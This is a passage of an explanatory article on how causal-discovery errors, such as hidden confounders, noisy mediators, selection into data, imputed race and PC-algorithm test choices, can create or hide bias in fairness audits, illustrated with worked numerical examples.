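# How causal discovery can introduce or amplify bias in fairness audits

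## What a fairness audit asks of a causal graph

A fairness audit examines whether, and by what route, a protected attribute (such as sex or race) affects an outcome (such as a salary, risk score or job offer). Comparing group averages can show that a gap exists, but not where it comes from. To trace the source, auditors use a causal graph, a diagram of variables in which arrows run from cause to effect and never form a cycle. When nobody knows the right graph, an auditor can use an algorithm or a language model to learn one, which is called causal discovery. If the learned graph has a wrong or missing arrow at the protected attribute, the auditor's conclusion can change.

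In 2018 census data on US government employees, men earn $14,000 a year more than women on average. Employers might pay women less for the same work. Being a woman might lead to a different education, family situation or kind of job, which in turn lowers pay. The two groups might also differ in age or nationality, in which case part of the gap is not an effect of sex. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, estimated that $9,980 of the gap is a direct effect of sex on pay and $5,126 comes through family status, education and work, while differences in age, race and nationality contribute −$1,675. (These sum to $13,431, slightly less than the full gap.) They had to decide beforehand that sex affects marital status but not age. Classifying the variables differently would give a different split from the same data.

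### Reading the graph

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a firm's job offers depend on the applicant's sex. If the recruiter takes sex into account, the graph has an arrow from sex to offer. If sex also influences which degree people take, and recruiters care about the degree, the graph has a path sex → degree → offer. The degree is then a mediator, a variable on a causal path from the protected attribute to the outcome. The indirect effect is the part of sex's effect that passes through mediators. The direct effect is the part that passes through no measured mediator, so if the degree column is deleted from the data, the degree's share of the effect counts as direct.

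A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. Hardly anything in a hiring file causes a person's sex, so confounding in an audit usually arises indirectly. For example, women in this trade may tend to leave it early, so that the women who apply are younger than the men, and older applicants may get more offers. Age does not determine sex, but some unmeasured history made the two correlate, which the graph shows with a double-headed arrow between them. Auditors still count age as a confounder because it can make sex and offers correlate even if sex has no effect on offers.

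A collider is the opposite arrangement, a common effect of two variables, and it misleads in the opposite way. Suppose half the men and half the women score high on a test, so that sex and score are unrelated. The firm interviews every high scorer and half of the low-scoring men. Out of 100 men and 100 women, 75 men and 50 women get an interview. All the interviewed women are high scorers, but only two thirds of the interviewed men are. An auditor who has only the interview records will find that sex predicts test scores, although it does not among all applicants.

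A proxy is a variable that carries information about the protected attribute, as first names do for sex and neighbourhood often does for race. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, treat a proxy as something the attribute influences and which, in the auditor's view, should not affect the decision. They contrast it with a "resolving variable", which the attribute also influences, but in a way the auditor accepts. Their example is department choice in university admissions. The two look identical on the graph, and no algorithm can learn from the data which is which, because the distinction is a judgement about fairness. A proxy also doesn't have to be an effect of the attribute. Plečko and Bareinboim allow a double-headed arrow between race and location to avoid claiming that either causes the other.

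### Setting a value instead of observing it

A causal effect is the difference in outcomes between setting the protected attribute A to one value and setting it to another. Setting A to the value a is written do(A = a). On the graph, this means removing every arrow that points into A, fixing its value and letting everything downstream respond as usual. (Whether it makes sense to speak of setting a person's race is disputed.) In *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) distinguish P(y | a), which describes the people who happen to have the value a, from P(y | do(a)), which describes the whole population if everyone had it.

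Their example is an invented system that decides which teachers to fire. The attribute at issue is whether a teacher's class starts the year at a low or high level. Half of the schools are in rich neighbourhoods, where 80% of classes start high, and half are in poor ones, where 20% do. In poor neighbourhoods, the system fires 1% of teachers with low-level classes and 2% of those with high-level classes. In rich neighbourhoods, it fires 25% and 6.75%, respectively.

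The system fires 5.8% of teachers with low-level classes and 5.8% of teachers with high-level ones, so an auditor who compared raw rates would find no disparity. But neighbourhood is a confounder, since it influences both the level of the class and the firing decision. With neighbourhoods left as they are, the system would fire 13% of teachers if every class were low-level and 4.4% if every class were high-level. The raw rates matched only because low-level classes are rare in the neighbourhoods where having one puts a teacher at high risk of being fired.

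### The measures

Write a₁ and a₀ for the two values of the attribute (men and women, say) and y for the outcome in question. The raw gap has the technical name total variation:

TV = P(y | a₁) − P(y | a₀)

The total effect replaces observing with setting:

TE = P(y | do(a₁)) − P(y | do(a₀))

If a single confounder C explains all the confounding, an auditor can compute the total effect from ordinary data by comparing the groups within each level of C and then averaging over the population:

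TE = Σ_c [P(y | a₁, c) − P(y | a₀, c)] × P(c)

Two further measures divide the total effect by route. For the natural direct effect, change the attribute from a₀ to a₁ but hold the mediator at whatever value it would have taken under a₀. In the hiring case this means treating women as the recruiter treats men, while leaving their degrees alone. For the natural indirect effect, do the reverse: let the recruiter go on treating them as women, but give them the degrees they would have had as men. With one mediator C and no confounding, the formulas are:

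NDE = Σ_c [P(y | a₁, c) − P(y | a₀, c)] × P(c | a₀)

NIE = Σ_c P(y | a₀, c) × [P(c | a₁) − P(c | a₀)]

The weight in the direct effect is P(c | a₀), the mediator's distribution in the baseline group. It is easy to write P(c) by mistake. Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, do so when they compare a graph in which C is a mediator with one in which it is a confounder, and they conclude that the direct effect has the same formula in both. Their own definition, which holds the mediator at its a₀ value, implies otherwise. (They estimated the effects in their experiments with a separate software package, so the slip need not have touched those results.)

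How much can one arrow matter? Take the teacher numbers and change the labels. Let A be sex, C the field of a person's degree and Y a job offer. Now the arrow between A and C has to run from A to C, because a degree does not determine anyone's sex. No probability in the data has changed. The results, in percentage points, are:

| Measure | C is a confounder (C → A) | C is a mediator (A → C) |
|---|---|---|
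| Total variation | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect | −8.63 | 0 |
| Natural direct effect | −8.63 | −2.85 |
| Natural indirect effect | 0 | +14.40 |

With the wrong weight, the direct effect in the right-hand column would have been −8.63, three times too large. The column also shows that the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. The effect of sex on offers differs between degree fields, so it matters which route changes first. Plečko and Bareinboim use an identity that always holds, in which the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of going back from a₁ to a₀. Here both effects are −2.85, so the total is zero.

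A total effect of zero can hide two effects that cancel, and the raw gap is an even poorer guide to the causal paths involved. Plečko and Bareinboim give two models of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, that both produce the 14-point gap between men and women in their data. In one, admission depends on the department but not on gender, and in the other the reverse is true.

### The standard fairness model

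Drawing every arrow among a dozen variables is hard, and for many audits it is also unnecessary. The standard fairness model, which Plečko and Bareinboim proposed, sorts the variables into four boxes: the protected attribute, the outcome, the confounders Z (which the attribute does not influence) and the mediators W (which it may). Arrows run from the attribute to the mediators and the outcome, from the confounders to both of those as well, and from the mediators to the outcome. A double-headed arrow links attribute and confounders. Apart from that one, the model assumes no hidden common causes between the boxes. The direct effect then becomes:

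NDE = Σ_z Σ_w [P(y | a₁, z, w) − P(y | a₀, z, w)] × P(w | a₀, z) × P(z)

The arrows inside a box of variables, such as the mediators, provably make no difference to the total, direct and indirect effects. An algorithm can therefore get the link between education and working hours backwards without harming the audit, provided that both stay among the mediators and the auditor does not need each one's separate share. An error that moves marital status out of the mediator box, however, can change the estimated effects. How much an error in a learned graph matters depends on where it falls, and most of the dangerous errors involve arrows into or out of the protected attribute.

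The most dangerous arrow is the one from the attribute to the outcome. Plečko and Bareinboim define direct discrimination as existing exactly when the attribute is a parent of the outcome, meaning one of the inputs to the process that produces it. This is stricter than checking whether the natural direct effect is zero. In one of their examples, a startup's hiring rule puts young women 20 percentage points behind young men, and older men 20 points behind older women. With equal numbers of young and old applicants, the natural direct effect is zero, although the rule uses sex for every applicant. The effect is 3.6 points against women when calculated only for the women, who tend to be younger than the men, and 20 points when calculated only for young applicants. A nonzero estimate is therefore evidence of the arrow (if the boxes are right), but a zero estimate does not prove its absence.

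When an analyst draws a causal graph by hand, an arrow means only that an effect is possible, and the real assumptions are the arrows left out. The Berkeley graph, for example, has an arrow from gender to admission even in the model where gender has no effect. An auditor who has used an algorithm to learn the graph from data is more likely to treat the arrow itself as the finding.

### When nobody has the graph

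All of these measures require a graph, or at least the four boxes. Binkytė and colleagues call the lack of a known graph the main impediment to causal work on fairness, and they point out that most earlier methods assumed one. Experts can draw a graph, but they may disagree, and nobody can run an experiment that assigns people a sex or a race. Auditors can't rely on statistics alone either, because Kilbertus and colleagues proved that no criterion computed only from the observed data can, in general, determine whether a predictor discriminates by a route the auditor has not accepted. Their proof uses two graphs that generate the same data. This requires some variables to be independent by numerical coincidence rather than because of the graph's structure, which they argue happens naturally when somebody designs a predictor.

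Causal discovery learns the graph by statistical search, by questioning a language model, or by both. The learned graph can contain a false link, which doesn't exist in the process behind the data. It can also lack a link that does exist in that process, or have a true link pointing the wrong way. The evidence that such errors affect the fairness verdict is recent and mostly comes from benchmarks. In *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues, 2026), the fairness verdict differed from the reference verdict in 12 of 15 language-model runs.

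UCI Adult is one of two public datasets used often in this work. It holds 48,842 records of people from the United States, each with 14 attributes covering education, employment and demographics. The outcome is whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the usual protected attributes are sex and race. Binkytė and colleagues ran four discovery methods on a version with 32,561 records, and only one drew an arrow from sex to income.

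COMPAS is a risk-scoring tool for criminal justice. The COMPAS dataset, compiled by the news organisation ProPublica, covers defendants in Broward County, Florida. Race is the protected attribute, and the other variables include age, sex and prior offences. Papers differ in the outcome they audit. Plečko and Bareinboim audit the tool's prediction and report that it classifies non-white people as high-risk 9 percentage points more often than white people. Binkytė and colleagues use a different outcome, whether the person went on to commit a violent crime within two years, so the effect sizes in the two papers do not measure the same thing.

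Neither dataset comes with a verified causal graph. Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, note that without one for Adult, it is hard to tell whether a path that an algorithm finds is a real mechanism of bias or an artefact of the search. The split vote on the arrow from sex to income illustrates the problem, because one side must be wrong and there is no verified graph to show which.

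### What "spurious" means

The literature uses the word "spurious" for three unrelated things, and a reader who mixes them up will misread the results.

When a gap is decomposed, the spurious effect is the part of the association between attribute and outcome that comes from confounding. It equals the total variation minus the total effect. In the teacher example it is +8.63 points, which exactly cancels a total effect of −8.63. Despite the name, both the confounder and the association are real. A learned graph can change which variables count towards the spurious effect. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) compared a learned graph with one they had built with a clinical expert. They applied both to the same records of 299 heart failure patients, with gender as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. Under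 the learned graph, every covariate except ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the heart pumps out per beat) moved from the indirect effect to the spurious effect.

A "spurious link", by contrast, is a false link in the graph. Zanna and Sano use the word in this sense when they warn that discovery methods can bias a fairness audit by inferring spurious links involving sensitive features.

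The remaining usage is a count of "spurious paths", which Zanna and Sano (2025) define in an earlier paper, *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring*, as paths that start at the protected attribute and never reach the outcome. They keep this definition in the later paper. Such a path can be genuine. If sex influences which sports people play, and sport has no effect on pay, the count includes the path from sex to sport even though no link is false and there is no confounding. The count can also rise because the algorithm misses a link. Suppose the true graph contains sex → education → income and the algorithm fails to find the second arrow. The path from sex to education then stops before income, so part of a real indirect effect is counted as a spurious path.

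## Choosing data and variables: how hidden causes, proxies and selection create false links

A causal discovery search can link a protected attribute to an outcome it doesn't directly affect, even when the search runs correctly on unlimited records. Broadly, the search links two variables unless they are independent given some set of the other variables in the data. There may be no such set if the data lack an important cause or leave out people whom an earlier decision excluded.

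### Causes of sex and causes of race

A false link can appear when something missing from the dataset causes both the protected attribute and the outcome. Hardly anything could do this for sex, because chance settles a child's sex at conception. Boys and girls are therefore born to parents with much the same incomes, schooling and home towns. If the men and women in a dataset differ in something fixed before their birth, the most likely explanation is that sex affected who got into the data.

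Race is harder, because children inherit it from the same people who give them a home, a nationality and perhaps some money. Suppose a bank lends more readily to people from wealthy families, and the auditor's data doesn't include family wealth. Race will predict who gets a loan even if nobody at the bank knows the applicants' race, and the search may link race directly to the loan decision.

Family wealth could be a confounder or a mediator here, depending on when the analysis starts. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, point out that race has no clear moment of "assignment". Even birth is not an ultimate starting point, because an analysis could begin with the race of the parents. Family wealth is a confounder if the analysis starts at the applicant's birth, but a mediator of the effect of the parents' race if it starts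 a generation earlier.

Many studies therefore look at race as somebody perceived it when making a particular decision. Gaebler and colleagues imagine editing the race stated in a police report before a prosecutor reads it. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, imagine replacing the civilian in a police encounter with a comparable person of another race, in the same place and doing the same thing. This makes the order of events clear, since nothing that happened before the officer saw the civilian can be an effect of what the officer saw. But it also treats earlier events as fixed background, such as a police department's decision to send more officers into Black neighbourhoods. Because a column headed "race" fits all of these questions, an auditor has to decide which one to ask.

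### A hidden cause of the mediator and the outcome

Conception randomises sex, but not what happens to people afterwards. Take an invented firm in which sex affects pay only through job grade. Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, M the grade, Y the pay, and U a skill that managers notice but the file doesn't record. Then:

M = A + U + e

Y = M + U + v

The terms e and v represent luck. U and e are independent, and each has a bell-shaped distribution with variance 1. The firm promotes men one grade higher than equally skilled women. It then pays everyone by grade and skill, without regard to sex.

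Now compare a man and a woman who are both in grade 1. He got that grade for being a man, so his skill and luck add up to 0. Hers add up to 1. Skill and luck vary equally, so on average half of her 1 is skill. He therefore earns 1 on average, and she earns 1.5. For the whole firm:

E[Y | A, M] = 1.5M − 0.5A

The coefficient of A is −0.5, but it should be 0 because sex has no direct effect on pay. An auditor would report that the firm underpays men for their grade, even though the only sex discrimination in the firm favours men. The coefficient of grade is also wrong (1.5 instead of 1), and the two errors cancel in the total effect, which is still correct at 1. A correct total effect therefore doesn't show that the split between direct and indirect effects is correct.

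With other strengths for the arrows, M = aA + gU + e and Y = bM + hU + v, the false coefficient is:

−a × g × h × Var(U) / (g² × Var(U) + Var(e))

The false direct effect of sex on pay disappears only if sex doesn't affect grade or if the hidden skill doesn't affect both grade and pay. When the skill affects grade and pay in the same direction, the false direct effect has the opposite sign to the effect of sex on grade.

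Leaving grade out of the analysis wouldn't separate sex from pay either, because sex affects pay through grade (A → M → Y). Conditioning on grade blocks that path but opens A → M ← U → Y, because grade is a collider on it. This second path is an inducing path, which means that every measured variable between its two ends is a collider on the path and also a direct or indirect cause of one of the ends. When two variables have an inducing path between them, no set of measured columns can make them independent.

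Some search methods allow for hidden common causes. The best known is FCI (Fast Causal Inference), an extension of the widely used PC algorithm. FCI keeps the link between sex and pay too, but the link means less. It means only that no set of columns separated the two variables. Even if FCI directs it from sex to pay, the arrow means that sex is a cause of pay, possibly only through grade. Reading that arrow as a direct effect is a mistake. (Given just these three columns, FCI would link every pair and leave every direction open, because there are no independences to work from.)

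Sometimes a hidden cause can be detected from the data. Binkytė and colleagues describe a case with four measured variables, A, W, Y and Z. A affects W, Z affects Y, and W and Y are associated, but A is independent of Y and Z is independent of W. If W caused Y, A would be associated with Y through W. If Y caused W, Z would be associated with W through Y. Neither association exists, so a hidden cause must explain the association between W and Y. This reasoning can't reveal a hidden cause in the invented firm, because the mediator there does affect the outcome. Binkytė and colleagues call the assumption that there are no hidden confounders "very strong".

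The assumption that there are no hidden common causes is hard to believe for the Adult data. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, list influences on income that the dataset doesn't directly record, including inherited wealth, discrimination and unequal access to education. They ran three algorithms on the same columns. PC and GES (Greedy Equivalence Search), which both make this assumption, each found a directed path from sex to salary. With FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, the only fully directed path to salary from the attributes they examined came from marital status, and they treated sex, race and age as unresolved. The case for a direct effect of sex on income in these data therefore depends on an assumption that few people would make about income, although these results don't rule out such an effect. Auditors can at least calculate how strong a hidden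 cause would have to be to change the conclusion, using tools from Kilbertus (2021), *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*.

### A mediator recorded with error

Even if the file has a column for every cause, the columns may be inaccurate. Suppose another firm pays for experience and ignores sex. Men have one unit more experience than women on average, and each unit of experience adds one unit of pay. The firm knows how experienced its staff are, but the auditor has only their rough answers to a questionnaire. Within each sex, 70% of the variance in the answers reflects real differences in experience and the rest is random error, so the within-group reliability, λ, is 0.7.

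Set the women's average at 0 and the men's at 1, and take a man and a woman who both have a recorded experience of 1. His record is average for a man, so the best estimate of his true experience is 1. Hers is one unit above the average for women, and only 70% of such a difference is real, so the best estimate for her is 0.7. He therefore earns 0.3 more than she does, although their records match. If the attribute's effect on the mediator is a and the mediator's effect on the outcome is b, the false direct effect is:

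ab(1 − λ)

When a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.7, this equals 0.3. It has the same sign as the real indirect effect, so part of the effect that runs through experience appears as unequal pay for equal experience.

The reliability in this formula must be measured within each sex. A figure for the whole workforce also counts the real difference between men and women, which makes the questionnaire look more reliable than it is. With equal numbers of men and women and a variance of 1 in each sex's answers, overall reliability would be 0.76, and an auditor who used that figure would predict a false effect of 0.24.

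A larger sample shrinks the random error in the estimate but not the bias, so a test becomes more likely to detect the false effect. Suppose everything else that affects pay has a variance of 1. A test at the usual 5% level would then detect the false effect about 23% of the time with 100 records and 97% of the time with 1,000. With as many records as the Adult dataset has, the false effect would be about 27 times its standard error.

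Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found the same problem in regressions of the kind common in psychology, with false positive rates that in some cases approached 100%. The rates were highest when reliability was moderate rather than low. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* disputes this pattern, using a derivation that doesn't require the exposure and the confounder to be equally reliable. The formula above is consistent with that objection. If sex is recorded accurately and only the mediator is noisy, the false effect grows as the mediator's reliability falls. If both columns become noisier together, the recorded attribute eventually carries no information, so it can't show a false effect.

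For causal discovery, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error*, worked out what noise does to the tests behind the links. In their example, a variable in the middle has a correlation of ρ with each of two others, which are independent once it is held fixed. The middle variable is a common cause, but a mediator would produce the same correlations. If γ is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the true variable, holding the noisy version fixed leaves the outer two with a partial correlation of:

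γ²ρ² / (1 + γ² − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.6 and as much noise as real variation (γ = 1), the false partial correlation is 0.22, and the correlation between the mediator and each of its true neighbours drops from 0.6 to 0.42. As the noise grows, the false partial correlation rises towards 0.36 and the true correlations fall towards zero. With enough noise, a search may drop the real links to the mediator and keep the false one that bypasses it.

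FCI doesn't solve this problem because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it can't recover the structure among the true variables behind the recorded ones. In the firm with the questionnaire, FCI would link sex to pay. That link would correctly describe the recorded columns, since sex affects pay by a route that the questionnaire doesn't fully capture, but it would misrepresent how the firm sets pay.

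If the auditor knows how large the errors are, the problem is easy to fix. Zhang and colleagues note that one can then calculate the covariances of the true variables and run an ordinary algorithm on those. When the size is uncertain, *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (2018) proposes a correction that carries the uncertainty into the partial correlations. The auditor could also estimate λ by measuring the mediator a second time for some of the staff, provided the errors on the two occasions are unrelated. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* observes that errors in mediators have been discussed much less than confounding. It mentions educational tests and self-reports as typical noisy measures, and audits often rely on these.

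### Who gets into the data

Flip two fair coins, A and Q, for each person in a population, and put the person in the dataset if either coin shows 1. Let the outcome Y equal Q, and don't record Q. A has nothing to do with Y, and in the population half of each group has Y = 1. But anyone with A = 0 needed Q = 1 to get into the dataset:

| Share with Y = 1 | A = 0 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 0.5 | 0.5 |
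| Dataset | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Any competent search would link A to Y here, and no column in the dataset could remove the link. Adding Q would remove it, because everyone with Q = 1 has Y = 1, whatever their A, and the group with Q = 0 has nobody with A = 0 to compare.

Police records can mislead through selection, because officers stop only some of the people they see and usually only the stops leave a record. Knox and colleagues describe officers who stop white civilians only for serious crimes, such as assault, but stop nonwhite civilians whatever they are doing. Since the white civilians in the records are all suspected of something serious, officers will have used force on a larger share of them than of the nonwhite civilians. An analyst would conclude that the police are biased against white people.

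To estimate the size of the problem, Knox and colleagues reanalysed records of police stops in New York City from 2003 to 2013. An analysis that ignored selection suggested that racial bias had led officers to handcuff 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians. Their corrected estimate was about 56,000. Likewise, the share of uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians that were discriminatory rose from 10% to 39%. The correction requires a figure for how many of the stops would not have happened to a white civilian, which the records can't supply. Knox and colleagues took it from other research and set it at about a third. (A *Corrigendum* (2026) reports that a coding error put this figure at 0.35 instead of 0.32 for Black civilians in one table. Fixing it changes the numbers slightly and the conclusions not at all.)

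They also assume that stops that depend on race are no more likely to involve force than stops officers would make regardless of race. If that is wrong, selection can create a false link between race and force rather than conceal a true one. Suppose calm officers stop 50 out of 100 white civilians and 50 out of 100 minority civilians, and never use force. Aggressive officers stop 10 out of 100 white civilians and 50 out of 100 minority civilians, and use force every time. In the records, half of the minority stops involve force but only a sixth of the white stops do, even though no officer treats the two groups differently once a stop has begun.

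Gaebler and colleagues are more optimistic about such data. They consider a prosecutor who decides whether to charge people the police have arrested. The arrests may be discriminatory, but they happened before the prosecutor learned anyone's race. If the auditor has all the information the prosecutor used, comparing similar cases shows whether race affected the charging decision. Formally, among arrested people with the same recorded characteristics, race must be independent of the decisions the prosecutor would make if the file said "Black" or "white". They call this condition subset ignorability. If the prosecutor also read witness statements that the auditor doesn't have, and these differ between the groups, the estimate will be biased. On this view, the problem in the coin example is that Q is missing from the data.

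Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, replied that subset ignorability is not credible for police use of force. Their graph has the same structure as the promotion example: race affects the stop, and an officer's unrecorded suspicion affects both the stop and the use of force. In that graph, subset ignorability holds automatically only if race doesn't affect stops or if nothing unrecorded affects both decisions. Otherwise, it holds only if the biases cancel exactly. Even randomly assigning civilians of different races to encounters wouldn't help, because officers would still choose whom to stop.

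The two groups disagree less than it first appears. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination in the use of force is hard to measure when the same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force. A prosecutor who works only from a file that the auditor can also read comes close to Knox and colleagues' case in which nothing unrecorded affects the decision, so an auditor can defend a direct link from race to charging in that setting. A direct link from race to force, learned from stop records alone, needs much more support.

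Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, avoid the problem by asking how race affects the risk of force over the whole encounter, including the decision to stop. They multiply the risk ratio among recorded stops by a correction factor:

(odds that a stop involves a minority civilian) / (odds that an encounter does)

If minority civilians make up 80% of stops but 25% of encounters, the factor is 4 (80/20) divided by ⅓ (25/75), or 12. For Black and white civilians in the New York data, the uncorrected ratio was 1.29. The corrected ratios ranged from 13.6 to 32.3, depending on the survey used to estimate the racial make-up of encounters.

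These surveys counted residents or people's contacts with the police, not everyone an officer saw, and Zhao and colleagues call them crude approximations. Knox and colleagues are sceptical of using population figures because police often stop people who live elsewhere. One New York precinct is Central Park, where the census recorded 25 residents. The corrected ratios also include the higher chance of being stopped, so they are not direct effects. But even the lowest of them is far above 1.29. Zhao and colleagues also show that race can raise both the chance of a stop and the chance of force after it, and still have a negative average effect among the people stopped.

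According to *Post-treatment problems* (2025), estimating how race affects stops requires the number of encounters as well as the number of stops, and hardly any police force has the number of encounters. Researchers sometimes compare daytime traffic stops with those at night, when officers are less likely to see a driver's race. This assumes that the same mix of people drives at both times. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) notes that most research on racial composition and policing has ignored both selection and unmeasured confounding.

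The benchmark datasets in fairness research have the same weakness. Everyone in the COMPAS data is there because a police officer decided to arrest them. The Adult dataset leaves out people who reported no working hours, and sex can affect whether someone has a job. If ambition or family support affects both employment and income, the women in Adult may differ from the men in ways the data doesn't record.

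### Proxies and imputed race

A proxy can pass on an effect of the protected attribute, or it can merely indicate group membership. If a lender sets its terms by neighbourhood, and race influences where people live, then neighbourhood passes on an effect of race. Whether that counts as discrimination is a separate question. If an applicant's first name is in the auditor's file but the lender never sees it, the name passes on no effect and predicts the lender's decision only because it predicts race. Once the search takes race into account, that association should disappear.

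This works only if the race column is accurate. Kilbertus and colleagues note that in practice people often have only imperfect measurements of the protected attribute. Suppose a lender refuses 40% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants and takes no notice of where they live. There are equal numbers of both, and 90% of each group live in neighbourhoods where their own group is the majority. The race column is correct for 80% of people, with the errors scattered at random. The refusal rates in the file are then:

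| Recorded race | Mostly white neighbourhood | Mostly Black neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| White | 20.5% | 33.8% |
| Black | 26.2% | 39.5% |

Recorded race makes a difference of about 6 percentage points when neighbourhood is held fixed, and neighbourhood makes a difference of about 13 when recorded race is held fixed. The true figures are 20 for race and 0 for neighbourhood. Neighbourhood appears to matter because it helps identify people whose race was recorded wrongly. Someone recorded as white in a mostly Black neighbourhood is more likely than not to be Black.

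In a sample of 500 applicants, a test at the 5% level would detect the neighbourhood link about four times in five and the race link less than one time in four. The graph would therefore typically show race affecting refusals only through neighbourhood. The auditor would then report an indirect effect, even though the lender is refusing people because they are Black.

The problem gets worse when the race column is a guess. Where firms don't record race, auditors often impute it, usually from surnames and addresses. If an auditor imputes race from neighbourhood alone, everyone in a neighbourhood has the same imputed race, so the column can't explain any differences between neighbours. The search will then drop the link from race to refusals and assign the whole association, a gap of 16 points in this example, to neighbourhood. The same thing happens if the auditor imputes race from surname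 and neighbourhood and leaves both columns in the search, because imputed race then adds no information beyond those two columns.

Deleting the neighbourhood column isn't a safe solution. Imputed race would regain its link to the lender's decisions, but it would also have one if the lender decided by neighbourhood and ignored race, so the two lenders can look exactly the same. How much imputation distorts a real audit depends on its accuracy, which the auditor can check only if some of the people have also stated their race. The errors are unlikely to be as evenly spread as in this example, since a method that relies on addresses will be least accurate for people who live where their group is a minority.

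An experiment can sometimes settle whether a proxy passes on an effect. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that intervening on a proxy is easier than intervening on race itself. A researcher can send out identical job applications under different names. If employers respond differently to different names, the arrow from name to outcome is real. The same method works for hobbies listed on a CV, but it would be much harder to use for work history.

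### Questions to ask before the search

Zanna and colleagues propose a "Causal Card", a form that accompanies a fairness claim and lists its assumptions, known omissions, suspected hidden mechanisms and relevant proxies. Much of it can be filled in before anyone runs an algorithm, when there is not yet a result to defend. For a particular dataset, an auditor could start with these questions:

1. What had to happen before a person could appear in this file? If the protected attribute could have affected any of those steps, does anyone have a count of the people who didn't get through?
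2. From what moment does the audit treat the attribute as given? Which columns describe things that were already settled by then? If men and women differ on those, selection is the first thing to suspect.
3. What did the decision-maker know that the file leaves out? Would it also have affected any of the mediators, as the unrecorded skill affected job grade?
4. Is each mediator the thing that the decision-maker reacted to, or only a rough record of it? How reliable is the record within each group, and could the auditor measure it again for a few hundred people?
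5. Who filled in the protected attribute: the person, an official going by appearance, or a program? If a program did, which columns did it use, and are those columns also going into the search?
6. Which of the proxies could the decision-maker actually see?

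## Running a statistical search: how links are added and lost

Even with accurate data on every relevant variable for everyone concerned, a search can return the wrong graph. It has to decide from a limited number of records which variables are independent, and a wrong decision adds or removes a link. *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) defines both kinds of discrimination as effects that travel along particular paths of the graph. Under that definition, if a search wrongly removes a link, the audit will miss any discrimination that travels along it.

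### How the PC algorithm works

PC is named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Binkytė and colleagues report that earlier causal work on fairness either assumed a graph or used the version of PC in Tetrad, a free software package.

Take an invented firm that promotes people according to their sex and experience, and then pays everyone by grade alone. The true graph has three arrows: sex → grade, experience → grade and grade → pay. PC starts with a link between every pair of variables and then works as follows:

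1. It tests each pair for independence with nothing held fixed. Sex and experience are independent, so PC deletes their link. It also stores the variables it held fixed, called the separating set, which is empty here.
2. It tests the remaining pairs while holding one neighbouring variable fixed, then two, and so on. Among people in the same grade, neither sex nor experience predicts pay. PC deletes both of those links and stores grade as the separating set.
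3. It looks for colliders. Sex and experience both have a link to grade but not to each other, and grade is not in their separating set. Grade must then be a collider, so PC points both arrows into it.
4. It directs the other links so that no new colliders or cycles appear. If pay pointed into grade, grade would be a collider between sex and pay, but step 2 has already ruled that out. The arrow therefore runs from grade to pay.

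PC never restores a link it has deleted. As *An empirical study of one of the simplest causal prediction algorithms* points out, errors can spread because each test depends on the results of earlier ones.

The user sets a significance level, α, and PC keeps a link only if every test on it gives a p-value below α. Tetrad's default is 0.01, although its manual recommends 0.05 for categorical data. For continuous data, the usual test is Fisher's z:

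T = ½ × |ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))| × √(n − |Z| − 3)

Here r is the correlation between the two variables after holding the variables in the set Z fixed, |Z| is the number of variables in that set, and n is the number of records. At α = 0.01, the search keeps the link if T exceeds 2.58.

Fisher's z assumes straight-line relationships and bell-shaped distributions. A yes/no protected attribute violates the second assumption, but that alone does little harm in a large sample. Turning other categories into numbers can do much more harm. Suppose the auditor codes marital status alphabetically, with 1 for divorced, 2 for married and 3 for never married. Regardless of sex, 50% of married people and 10% of everyone else have a high income. Married people make up 60% of men and 20% of women, and the rest of each sex is split equally between the other two categories.

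Sex has no direct effect on income here. But the average code is 2 for both sexes, and income peaks in the middle of the scale, so a straight line fitted to income against the code is flat. Adjusting for the code with this line therefore removes none of the gap between men and women (34% against 18%), and the whole gap looks like a direct effect of sex.

Other tests handle categories directly. The G² test compares counts within every combination of the variables held fixed, so it needs enough people in each combination. In Adult, marital status has 7 values, education 16 and type of employer 8, which makes 896 combinations. With 32,561 records, the average combination contains 36 people, of whom only about one would belong to a group that makes up 3% of the population. The conditional Gaussian test allows a mixture of categories and numbers. It assumes that the numbers follow a bell curve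 within each combination of categories, but working hours don't, because so many people work 40 hours a week.

### When two effects cancel

PC also assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. Discrimination can break this assumption. Let A be 1 for women and 0 for men, M a person's training and Y their pay:

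M = A + e

Y = 0.5M − 0.5A + v

Women have one more unit of training than men, and each unit adds 0.5 to pay. The firm also pays women 0.5 less than equally trained men. The two effects cancel, so men and women earn the same on average.

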